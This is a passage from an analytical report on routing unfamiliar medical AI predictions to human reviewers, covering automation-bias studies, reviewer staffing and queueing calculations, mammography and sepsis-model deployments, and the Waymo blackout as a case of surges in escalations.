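Escalation is based on the assumption that a person does better than the model where the model is weak. This is often doubtful, because the doctor may also have seen few patients of the kind that are rare in the training data.

Studies of skin disease provide good evidence that AI models and doctors share weaknesses. In *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) tested AI models on 656 images with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy. Both the models and dermatologists did worse on dark skin and uncommon diseases. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) asked 389 dermatologists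 and 459 primary care doctors to diagnose diseases from photographs. The dermatologists were right 38 percent of the time and the primary care doctors 19 percent, and both groups were about 4 percentage points less accurate on dark skin.

The second study also supports choosing reviewers carefully, because the dermatologists were twice as accurate as the primary care doctors. A specialist can therefore be the right reviewer even if specialists also find conditions harder to diagnose on dark skin. The doctors had only photographs, and a dermatologist who can examine the patient or take a biopsy should do better.

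Rarity can also make people miss things they would easily recognise. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for a target among other objects on a screen. The volunteers missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did. A flag could reduce this problem by gathering unusual cases into one queue, where they are less rare. In the earlier example, 2 percent of all patients were unfamiliar, but 27 percent of the flagged ones were.

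*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations on Human-AI Decision Making* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) tested how well people work with AI on unfamiliar cases. Online participants used an AI's advice to predict whether defendants would reoffend, or to identify a person's profession from a short biography. On familiar cases, people with AI advice did worse than the AI alone. The gap generally narrowed on unfamiliar cases, partly because the AI got worse, but people with AI advice still did not reliably beat the AI alone. The participants were not judges or recruiters, and professionals might have added more.

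Experts can reason from causes, as the toxicologist who reviewed compound 19 did, and such experiments barely measure this advantage. A doctor who has never seen a certain combination of diseases may still know that both damage the kidneys and that the kidneys clear the drug. When the reviewer has neither experience nor a causal explanation, the case should go to a specialist centre rather than to the next available doctor, who would be guessing just as the machine was.

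### Whether the reviewer should see the model's answer

Doctors often follow a wrong prediction even when they could have done better alone. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, their diagnoses were 73 percent accurate. Predictions from an ordinary model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, but predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. One bias was diagnosing pneumonia in every patient aged 80 or older. Showing some clinicians which parts of the X-ray the model had used could have exposed the problem, but it made no significant difference.

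Wrong AI suggestions mislead experienced reviewers too, though less often than inexperienced ones. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists were right 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 percent.

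Training in AI may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had already taken a course on using AI. Physicians who received only correct advice from a language model scored 85 percent on diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73 percent. In all three experiments the errors were far more common than they would be in a good product, so the overall harm in practice should be smaller, though not the harm to a patient who gets a wrong prediction.

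Withholding the prediction avoids most of this damage. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour et al., 2025) reports a study of 259 clinicians. Their accuracy was 66 percent without AI, 56 percent when they saw wrong predictions, and 64 percent when the model abstained on those cases instead, each plus or minus about 10 points. The harm from abstention mentioned earlier was in the type of mistake. Clinicians missed 18 percent more diagnoses and 35 percent more treatments than they did without AI. Perhaps some of them took the abstention to mean that the model had found nothing serious. If so, a clearer message might prevent many of these mistakes.

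*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2022) compared what to tell people when an AI defers a decision to them, using wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. People did best when they were told that the AI had deferred but not what it had predicted. Identifying wildlife is much easier than diagnosing a patient, but this is the closest test of the choice a hospital faces.

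A compromise is to have reviewers write down their own view before they see the model's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional view first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. The order may matter less when the AI is very good. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 70 clinicians, who were 85 percent accurate when a language model gave its opinion first and 82 percent accurate when they gave theirs first, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians without the model scored 75 percent, and the model alone scored 90 percent.

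The reviewer should know that a case was flagged, but should record their own view before seeing the model's prediction. Ignoring a correct prediction loses less in flagged cases than for ordinary patients, because the hospital has set the threshold where the model tends to do worse than the hospital's doctors. The chest X-ray study by Sun, Strong and Noble suggests that the prediction can still be useful after the reviewer has recorded a view. If the reviewer and the model then disagree about something serious, a second doctor should read the case without seeing either opinion. Making the second reading automatic also gets around the radiologists' reluctance to consult a colleague.

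The software must run the novelty check before it displays the prediction. Otherwise the treating doctor sees the prediction before the flag, and the hospital needs to find someone else for an independent reading.

### What the flag should say

A single number is a poor way to warn people that an input is unfamiliar. In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021) converted novelty scores into a "confidence score" from 0 to 100, on which most familiar inputs scored at least 90. They showed simulated results from three health apps to 192 non-clinicians recruited online. Each participant saw 24 scenarios, half with the score, and reported how much they trusted each result and whether they would base a medical decision on it.

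The score had a moderate effect on trust (r = 0.39, where 0 means no effect and 1 is the maximum) and a weaker effect on medical decisions (r = 0.18). High scores changed people's trust more than low ones did. Participants also became fairly good at picking out the inputs that would get a high score. But the scenarios were hypothetical, and the study measured people's willingness to act, not whether they acted correctly.

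The same paper gives a good reason not to use such a score by itself. Park and colleagues tested an app that classifies lung sounds, which was 78.5 percent accurate on familiar recordings but only 2.1 percent accurate on recordings from a different stethoscope. At the threshold they used for the score, Mahalanobis distance failed to detect 54 percent of the recordings from the different stethoscope. Those recordings would have received a confidence score of 90 or above, although the app was almost always wrong on recordings from that stethoscope. Calling the number "confidence" makes this worse, because many people would read 95 as a 95 percent chance that the answer is correct.

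A flag should instead describe what is unusual in words that a doctor can check. For the 50-year-old, it might read, "The training data included no Hispanic patients over 40." The doctor can then consider whether age or ethnicity affects this treatment. The flag should list a missing result or blurred image separately, since a new test may solve the problem.

When a combination of features is unusual, the explanation needs to describe the combination. In the earlier blood test example, each result was within range, so a list of the most unusual features would only confuse the doctor. It would be more useful to say that patients with a haemoglobin of 17 usually have a haematocrit of roughly 50 percent, and this patient's is 33. The 50 percent follows from the correlation of 0.9, because a haemoglobin of 17 is 1.5 standard deviations above average, which puts the expected haematocrit about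 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 standard deviations above average.

Images are harder to explain this way because a network's internal features have no names. Showing the reviewer the nearest training cases can help. A radiologist who sees that the closest matches to a scan all show a complete liver will quickly notice that part of this patient's liver is missing. The display should include each match's distance from the scan, since even the nearest case may be nothing like the patient's. It should hide the matches' diagnoses until the reviewer has formed a view, because those diagnoses could bias the reviewer as much as the model's prediction could.

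Showing the nearest cases can reveal private information about patients in the training data. Removing names does little to protect someone with a rare disease and an unusual combination of age and treatment. US privacy rules address part of this problem. Under one standard method of removing identifying details from health records, hospitals must group all ages over 89 together. A developer could show only averages over at least ten patients, but fewer than ten may be at all similar to the flagged case, and including more distant patients in the average hides details the reviewer needs.

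A hospital can avoid some of these limits by searching for similar patients in its own records, which its doctors may already have permission to see. The developer would supply only a description of what the training data lacked. The search may even find better matches than the training data contains, because the hospital may have treated kinds of patients that the data lacked. The flag can then also show how often the model and the doctors were wrong about past cases with similar novelty scores, who will review the case and by when, and what treatment the patient should receive until then.

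## What review costs in time, money and delay

A hospital can estimate how many reviewers it needs before it switches a detector on:

reviewers = (cases per day × flag rate × minutes per review) / productive minutes per reviewer per day

Suppose the software makes 1,000 predictions a day and flags 67 of them, the same 6.7 percent rate as the original threshold in the earlier example (670 flags in 10,000 cases). If a review takes five minutes and a doctor has 300 minutes a day for reviews, the hospital needs 67 × 5 / 300, or about 1.1 reviewers. Both time figures are assumptions that each hospital should replace with its own. The flag rate is harder to estimate and can change the number of reviewers much more.

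### How the flag rate drives the workload

A rule that flags every extrapolation creates many hours of review. In the veterans' data that Yousefzadeh and Cao studied, about 15 percent of the 209,715 records, or roughly 31,500, fell outside the convex hull. At an assumed five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 2,600 hours, or two years for a doctor who spends 1,300 hours a year on reviews. If the flag rate were near 50 percent, as in their other two datasets, the review would take about 8,700 hours.

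Five minutes per record may also be too short. Yousefzadeh and Cao describe one patient whose distance from the hull was about average for the records outside it. He was 59 and underweight, with an estimated kidney filtration rate of 5, when anything below 60 indicates kidney disease. The nearest point in the hull had a rate of 88. A doctor could hardly check a treatment recommendation for this man in five minutes. At 15 minutes per record, the total rises from 2,600 hours to 7,900. But the data include the number of days between visits, so some patients may appear more than once, and a second review of the same person should be quicker.

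The workload also depends on the detector, and the one in the earlier example was very good, with an AUROC of about 98 percent. In *CHILD*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a method that improves a detector for medical images during use, with a person's feedback on 5 percent of cases. Average AUROC on four benchmarks rose from 76 to 82 percent. If novelty scores follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 82 percent has to flag about half of all familiar patients to catch 90 percent of the unfamiliar ones. In the earlier example, that would mean about 5,100 flags instead of 670, and 420 hours of review instead of 56. Giving feedback adds work too, since someone has to look at 500 of every 10,000 cases.

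Two hospitals with the same software can have very different review workloads. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports that a single threshold flagged 5.0 percent of mammograms from Philips machines and 23.5 percent of those from Siemens machines. Yet Philips images accounted for 12 of the 16 cancers that ordinary screening found but the software would not have flagged. The software flagged suspected cancer, not unfamiliar images, but a novelty detector that reacts to equipment could vary just as much.

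### Why delay grows faster than the workload

The staffing formula gives the number of reviewers who would be busy every minute of their reviewing time. That is too few, because flagged cases arrive irregularly and a queue forms whenever several arrive close together.

The simplest queueing model has one reviewer, cases that arrive at random, and review times that vary widely around an average of s minutes. Let u be the utilisation, the share of the reviewer's time that reviews take up. The average time from flag to decision is then

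T = s / (1 − u)

A new case waits for the cases already there, each of which takes s minutes on average, and then for its own review. If cases arrive at a rate of a per minute and each stays for an average of T minutes, an average of a × T cases are present at any time. So T = s × a × T + s. Since s × a is the utilisation, u, this becomes T = uT + s, which gives the formula T = s / (1 − u).

The table shows the result for a six-minute review.

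| Flagged cases per hour | Utilisation | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 hours |

Going from 8 to 9.5 cases an hour adds 19 percent to the work but quadruples the delay. In this model, one case in 20 takes more than three times the average, which is 90 minutes at 8 cases an hour (80 percent utilisation) and six hours at 9.5 (95 percent).

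Real review times probably vary less than they do in the model. If every review took exactly six minutes, delays would be shorter, but the average time to a decision would still more than triple, from 18 minutes at 80 percent utilisation to 63 minutes at 95 percent. Neither version of the model covers a sudden surge, such as when a new scanner makes every image look unfamiliar.

A small change of threshold can therefore cause a long delay. In the earlier example, the looser threshold raised the number of flags from 670 to 1,170. A reviewer who had been busy 55 percent of the time would then be busy 96 percent of the time, and the average time to a decision would rise from 13 minutes to two and a half hours. A hospital that wants decisions within about half an hour should plan for reviewers to be busy 80 percent of the time, which raises the number of reviewers needed in the first example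 from 1.1 to 1.4.

### What two mammography programmes measured

The best measurements of how AI changes reviewers' workload come from breast cancer screening. In two large studies, software chose which mammograms should get more attention from radiologists based on how likely they were to show cancer, not how unfamiliar they were. The studies therefore show how this way of routing cases affects workload, but not what routing by unfamiliarity would achieve.

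The Swedish trial MASAI randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) explains that the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, which were 7.2 percent of the total, and one radiologist read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas on those that scored 8 or more.

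*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, an observational study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, but each could choose whether to use the AI. The software labelled more than half of the mammograms "normal". If a radiologist was about to clear a mammogram that the software had rated highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again.

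| | MASAI, with AI | MASAI, without AI | PRAIM, with AI | PRAIM, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings per woman | 1.15 | 2.07 | At least 2 | At least 2 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 20.9 | 19.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

In MASAI, radiologists did 61,248 readings with AI and 109,692 without it, a reduction of 44 percent. With AI, they held 65 more consensus meetings, at which two radiologists discuss a difficult case, but these added very little work. They also recalled 83 more women and found 76 more cancers, so only seven more women had a false alarm.

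The final results address the concern that single reading might miss more cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's test that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse. Screening with AI found 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and gave the same share of healthy women a clear result.

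The trial can't show how much of this came from routing, because the software also pointed out suspicious areas to the radiologists. The saving in time was probably proportionally smaller than the saving in readings, because the eliminated readings were of low-risk mammograms, which are quick to read. In PRAIM, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on mammograms labelled "normal" and 67 seconds on the others. At 39 seconds each, the 48,444 readings that MASAI saved would come to about 525 hours over 20 months.

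MASAI also had a fallback for the 342 mammograms that the software failed to analyse, which two radiologists read in the usual way. This added almost no work because such failures were rare and the trial was still using the standard procedure for its control group. A hospital that had dismissed half its radiologists would find this harder to do.

Eisemann and colleagues adjusted the PRAIM figures in the table because radiologists didn't use the AI at random. Some read the "normal" mammograms in the AI program and switched to their old software for the harder ones. The team also ran several checks, but a randomised trial is still better evidence. Vara, which makes the AI program, employed some of the authors.

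Eisemann and colleagues also calculate that the workload would fall by 56.7 percent if nobody read the mammograms labelled "normal". PRAIM did not test this policy, and the reading times suggest that it would save only about 45 percent of radiologists' time. It would also have missed 20 cancers that radiologists in the AI group found in mammograms labelled "normal".

### A hospital system that flags unfamiliar patients

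Few figures exist on how often software in live use flags a patient as unfamiliar. The closest example is COMPOSER, a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes how COMPOSER compares each patient's data with stored examples from its training. If they aren't similar enough, it labels the case "indeterminate" instead of giving a risk score.

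In tests on past records of 515,720 patients, COMPOSER labelled between 14 and 25 percent of its predictions indeterminate, depending on the hospital and department. It made more than six million predictions in total. Reviewing a fifth of them for five minutes each would take doctors about 100,000 hours. Most of that time would go to repeat reviews, because the software repeatedly reassesses the same patients. An escalation rule for such a system should flag each patient once, and again only if something changes.

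COMPOSER raises no alarm for these cases and does not send them to anyone, so its novelty check reduces the staff's work. In intensive care at a hospital that had supplied no training data, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient per hour, compared with 0.296 for a simpler neural network. In a full 20-bed unit, that is about one false alarm an hour instead of six.

As with other models that abstain, staff may assume that a patient is fine when COMPOSER abstains. Its designers acknowledge that it is "not readily obvious" how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low-risk one. They suggest sorting indeterminate cases by cause, so that a patient with too many missing results gets more blood tests. In the median group of patients, COMPOSER rejected every prediction around the onset of sepsis for only 1.1 percent of those who had it.

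*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports what happened when two emergency departments in San Diego began using COMPOSER. It gives the number of sepsis alerts but not the number of indeterminate cases, so it doesn't show how many reviews an escalation rule would have required. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a newer system that still rejects unfamiliar cases. When COMPOSER's risk score is uncertain, the newer system uses a language model to consider 19 possible conditions, including several that resemble sepsis. This saves doctors time on uncertain cases but not on unfamiliar ones.

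### Alert fatigue

People who see too many false alarms begin to ignore all alarms. A false alarm therefore wastes the minutes it takes to dismiss and may also lead the reviewer to dismiss the next correct one. In the earlier example, 73 percent of flags at the original threshold were wrong. A doctor who notices this may soon spend 30 seconds on each flag instead of five minutes. The hospital's staffing estimate would then exceed the time doctors actually spend on review, and the reviews would prevent few errors.

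The San Diego hospitals kept alerts rare. COMPOSER produced 235 a month, or 1.65 per nurse, and nurses closed only about 6 percent without giving a response. In more than half of cases, they said they would notify a doctor immediately. Their responses stayed consistent over five months, which is encouraging, but five months is too short to show that fatigue won't set in later.

Reviewing a false alarm can still be useful. Shashikumar and colleagues found that about half of COMPOSER's false alarms concerned patients who had another serious problem within 72 hours, such as needing a ventilator. A reviewer who finds that a flagged patient resembles the training data may still notice a mistake in the record. A hospital should count such discoveries before it concludes that most of its flags are useless.

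### Costs outside the reviewer's office

Patients can lose more time than doctors do. If one in five of the 670 flagged patients had to make a half-day trip for another test, the trips would take 536 hours of patients' time, compared with 56 hours of doctors' time for the reviews. Nurses in Thailand discouraged patients from joining Google's eye study because of this kind of burden, which didn't appear in the clinics' budgets. In PRAIM, radiologists recalled 541 women after accepting an alert. The 337 who did not have cancer went through more tests and probably some anxious days.

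The detector needs upkeep. Brooks reports for the medical publisher Relias Media that San Diego's staff ran COMPOSER silently for nine months before showing nurses any alerts, and used the time to study when it made errors. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's mammography software at 12 British sites, where the threshold had to be recalibrated because the data had shifted. Each recalibration needs recent local cases with known outcomes and someone qualified to analyse them.

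Hospitals also need a plan for when the software stops working. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* reports that an overloaded processor caused a 14-day outage in software that finds broken ribs on X-rays, affecting 3,610 examinations. The outage did no harm because the software was running alongside the normal service. A hospital that relied on such software to clear routine examinations would have had about 258 more to read each day.

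Liability can give a hospital reasons both for and against installing a detector. A flag that nobody reviewed leaves a record that a patient's lawyer could use, so a cautious hospital might prefer not to have a detector. Coleman notes that unreliable devices also lead to lawsuits, and suggests that offering a similarity check shows a manufacturer's good faith. Regulators could strengthen the incentive to install a detector by treating a hospital that lacks one no more leniently than a hospital that ignored a flag.

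Often one party pays for reviews and another could make them cheaper. The hospital pays the reviewers and patients pay for their own travel, but the developer decides how good the detector is. A purchase contract could make the developer pay for the extra reviews when false alarms exceed an agreed rate. It would also need to set a minimum detection rate, or the developer could save money by making the detector less sensitive.

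Savings elsewhere may cover some of the cost of review. Hernström and colleagues say the value of the time saved in MASAI depends on the price of the AI system, and finding cancers earlier could reduce the cost of treatment. They had not finished the economic analysis when they published these results.

### Rich and poor hospitals

Coleman objects to expensive safeguards mainly because they would widen the gap between wealthy hospitals and those in rural or poor areas. A wealthy hospital could afford both the device and the experts needed to check it, while a poor one might afford neither.

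The staffing formula supports this concern. At the rate used above, a rural hospital that makes 50 predictions a day would have about three flags, or 17 minutes of work. It can't employ 6 percent of a specialist in the care of older people, so it would have to pay for one to be on call or send the patients elsewhere. Large hospitals can also use each reviewer more efficiently. At 95 percent utilisation, a six-minute case takes an average of two hours, including the wait, if two reviewers have separate queues, but about one hour if they share a queue, because neither is then idle while cases wait for the other.

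But going without review also causes harm, and the same hospitals may bear most of it. Coleman himself warns that poorer hospitals' limited expertise in AI may lead to safety problems that might not be seen at wealthier ones. If developers train their models mainly on patients from large city hospitals, rural patients will also be unfamiliar to the models more often. Rural hospitals would then have more errors to catch, with fewer people to do it. If they dropped review, their budgets would look better only because nobody would be counting the errors.

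A study in San Diego provides a little evidence that poorer hospitals can gain from a well-designed system. The death rate from sepsis across the two hospitals was 1.9 percentage points lower than Boussina and colleagues' model predicted it would have been without COMPOSER. The improvement was significant at the "safety net" hospital, which treats many patients who can't afford care elsewhere, but not at the more specialised one. However, the study compared results before and after COMPOSER was introduced without a control group, and two hospitals are too few to show why the results differed.

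Sharing reviewers would help more than dropping the safeguard. Several rural hospitals could send their flagged cases to one regional team, which would have enough work to employ specialists. This works for scans and records, which are easy to send, but less well when someone has to examine the patient. Coleman makes a similar argument for selling his similarity tool as standard software, so that many customers split the cost of developing it.

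### When review pays for itself

An hour of review finds far more in some cases than in others. In PRAIM, radiologists looked again at 2,233 mammograms after an alert and found 204 cancers. At the median reading time of 99 seconds, that is about 18 minutes per cancer, though the average time was probably longer and the second radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway. Among the 154,891 mammograms labelled "normal" in the same group, radiologists found 20 cancers. At 39 seconds per mammogram, that is 84 hours per cancer for one reader and twice that for two.

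The time it takes to find one cancer among mammograms that AI rates as safe varies with the software. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation in screening mammography* examined 85,220 mammograms that a program would have ruled out. Radiologists had caught 141 of the 223 with cancer, or one for every 604 mammograms. At the German reading speed, this is about six and a half hours of reading per cancer caught.

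A novelty rule might give a similar return. In the earlier example, 180 of the 670 flagged patients are unfamiliar. Suppose the model errs on 9 percent of unfamiliar patients and the reviewers on 4 percent, and that reviewing familiar patients prevents no errors. The reviews then prevent nine errors, with about six hours of review for each error prevented.

To decide whether that is worthwhile, a hospital has to extend the earlier cost rule from a single case to the whole programme. The programme breaks even when

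errors prevented × E = flags × (R + P) + F

E, the cost of an error, is again 2,000, and R, the cost of a review, is again 20. P is the average cost of extra tests and travel per flag, which is 20 if one flagged patient in five needs a test or trip that costs 100. F is the yearly cost of running the detector, assumed here to be 10,000.

| | Original threshold, 10,000 cases a year | Stricter threshold, 10,000 cases | Stricter threshold, 100,000 cases |
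|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 670 | 244 | 2,440 |
| Errors prevented | 9 | 7.3 | 73 |
| Value of errors prevented | 18,000 | 14,600 | 146,000 |
| Reviews | 13,400 | 4,880 | 48,800 |
| Tests and travel | 13,400 | 4,880 | 48,800 |
| Detector | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Net result | −18,800 | −5,160 | +38,400 |

At the original threshold, the programme loses money once tests, travel and upkeep are included, although its benefit of 18,000 exceeds the 13,400 cost of reviewers' time. The stricter threshold does better, but the programme still loses money at the smaller hospital, which would need about 21,000 cases a year to break even. A regional review service could reach that number by combining cases from several hospitals.

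If errors are more serious, with E at 20,000, both thresholds pay for themselves even at the smaller hospital, and the original one becomes the better choice because it prevents more errors.

The most uncertain input is how much more accurate the reviewers are than the model. With E at 2,000, the large hospital breaks even only if its reviewers' error rate on unfamiliar patients is at least 3.7 percentage points lower than the model's. With E at 20,000, a difference of about 0.4 points is enough.

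## When many cases are flagged at once

A hospital that hires only enough reviewers for its average number of flagged cases can be overwhelmed when one event makes many cases unfamiliar to the model on the same day. The best-documented surge of this kind involved driverless taxis. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road and waited for remote staff to respond.

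### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistance agent, and the car waits for the reply before going. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these checks early on "out of an abundance of caution", and they had worked well in smaller outages.

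In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) gave this timeline:

- 12 pm: The first signals go dark. For several hours the cars have no notable trouble with them.
- 3 pm: Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own buildings have lost power.
- 5 pm: Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number, and replies slow down.
- 5:55 pm: Waymo suspends its taxi service and speeds up efforts to park the cars or bring them back.

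The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the software could usually handle them. But the requests came so close together that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. That is about two stops per car, though news reports described it as 1,500 stalled cars. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. In more than 96 percent of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it.

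At least three of the stopped cars got in the way of emergency services, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) adds that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. The blackout had therefore overloaded a second queue, the hotline that firefighters needed to get the cars moved.

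Philip Koopman, a driverless car safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began having trouble. The timeline mostly supports him, because Waymo took almost an hour to act once the requests surged. Dark signals alone were no reason to stop at noon, though, since the cars were handling them. Waymo has since added an internal alert for surges in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there send fewer requests.

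The blackout is evidence of what happens after cases are flagged, when one cause fills the reviewers' queue. It doesn't show how well detectors find unfamiliar cases, because a car's request for help is not a formal novelty test. The software recognises a dark traffic signal and has a rule for it, and Waymo describes the request as a precaution. The comparison with a hospital is also limited, because a waiting car blocks other cars, while a patient's record can usually wait without delaying anyone else's.

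### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The agents answer specific questions from the software, which can reject their advice. They don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. A separate team in the United States handles collisions and contact with emergency services.

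This ratio can work only if few cars need help at the same moment. Suppose 800 cars in one city sent a request at once, and all 70 agents stopped other work to answer. Each agent would have 11 or 12 requests. If each request took 30 seconds, the last cars would wait nearly six minutes, and cars in other cities would get no help in the meantime.

Outsiders can't calculate whether 70 agents are enough even on a normal day, because they don't know how often the cars send requests for help. Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies for this figure in February 2026, and all seven refused to give it. His office published the findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo was the only company with agents overseas. They made up half of its remote workforce and had to hold a local driving licence, but not an American one. The average one-way delay in sending data between car and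 agent ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and no federal standard sets a limit.

Such delays could matter if an agent had to react to moving traffic, but for a stopped car, a tenth of a second is trivial compared with several minutes in a queue. Regulators would learn more from the request rate and the longest waits. Markey has asked the federal road safety agency to investigate and is preparing legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

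All seven companies also assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but an incident in Austin, Texas, casts doubt on this. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a school bus picking up children on the morning of 12 January 2026. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out. The car's software sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and an agent answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

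Markey's office asks whether the agent lacked an American licence or saw outdated images. The first explanation is unlikely, because the agent was in Michigan and the staff with foreign licences work abroad. The NTSB has not yet explained the mistake. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

Escalation made the outcome worse in this case, because the car had been right to stop. There is no sign that the agent was handling a surge. An agent with a dozen cars waiting would have even less time to study the picture, so faster answers during a surge may also be wrong more often.

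### Rules adopted since the blackout

California approved new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. When officials declare an emergency zone, companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. They must also report data on immobilised vehicles, and the department can limit the size of a fleet when safety requires it. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that remote assistants must have a driving licence but don't need the special permit proposed in an earlier draft.

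The 30-second limit covers calls from emergency officials, not requests from cars. In the safety case defined in California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company must describe what triggers remote assistance and how quickly agents respond, but the definition sets no maximum response time. So a company could answer its hotline promptly and still leave hundreds of cars waiting for an agent.

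A later state law, SB 1246, allows fines of up to $10,000 when a driverless vehicle blocks emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, and it requires stronger operator support from 2028 (International Business Times UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026)). The 40-minute ambulance delay would have exceeded that limit. A fine of this size may not lead companies to hire many more agents, but it gives them a reason to clear the most dangerous obstructions first.

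In July 2026, Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed federal standards to keep driverless cars out of the way of emergency services. He did so after more incidents in which Waymo's cars stalled or ran out of battery, most notoriously on the Fourth of July (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*). An update that tells cars about blackouts is unlikely to help much with holiday gridlock, so companies need a plan for surges whose cause they haven't foreseen.

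### Why an average flag rate is misleading

Staffing based on an average works well when flags arise independently, because the daily total then stays close to the average. Suppose a hospital's software makes n predictions a day, each with probability p of a flag, and the correlation between any two flags is r. The variance of the daily number of flags is

n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The hospital in the staffing example flagged 67 of its 1,000 predictions a day. If r is 0, the standard deviation is about 8, and the hospital gets more than 90 flags only about one day a year. At five minutes each, 90 reviews take 450 minutes. The hospital's 1.4 reviewers have 420 minutes a day, so they would finish early the next morning. If r is just 0.01, a correlation too weak to notice by comparing individual patients, the standard deviation rises to 26, and days with 120 flags are no longer unusual.

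A change that affects many patients at once can do far more damage. Suppose the hospital replaces a scanner that produces 400 of its 1,000 daily images, and the detector flags every image from the new machine. The other 600 images produce the usual 40 flags, for a total of 440. The staffing formula gives

440 × 5 / 300 = 7.3 reviewers

The hospital's 1.4 reviewers can handle 84 cases a day, so the backlog grows by 356 a day. If the developer recalibrates the detector after five days, 1,780 cases will be waiting by then. The reviewers will have time for only 17 cases a day beyond the usual 67, so clearing the backlog will take another 105 days.

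The difference between mammography machines mentioned earlier makes such a jump plausible. If a clinic switched from Philips to Siemens machines, its number of flagged cases could rise almost fivefold overnight without any change in its patients.

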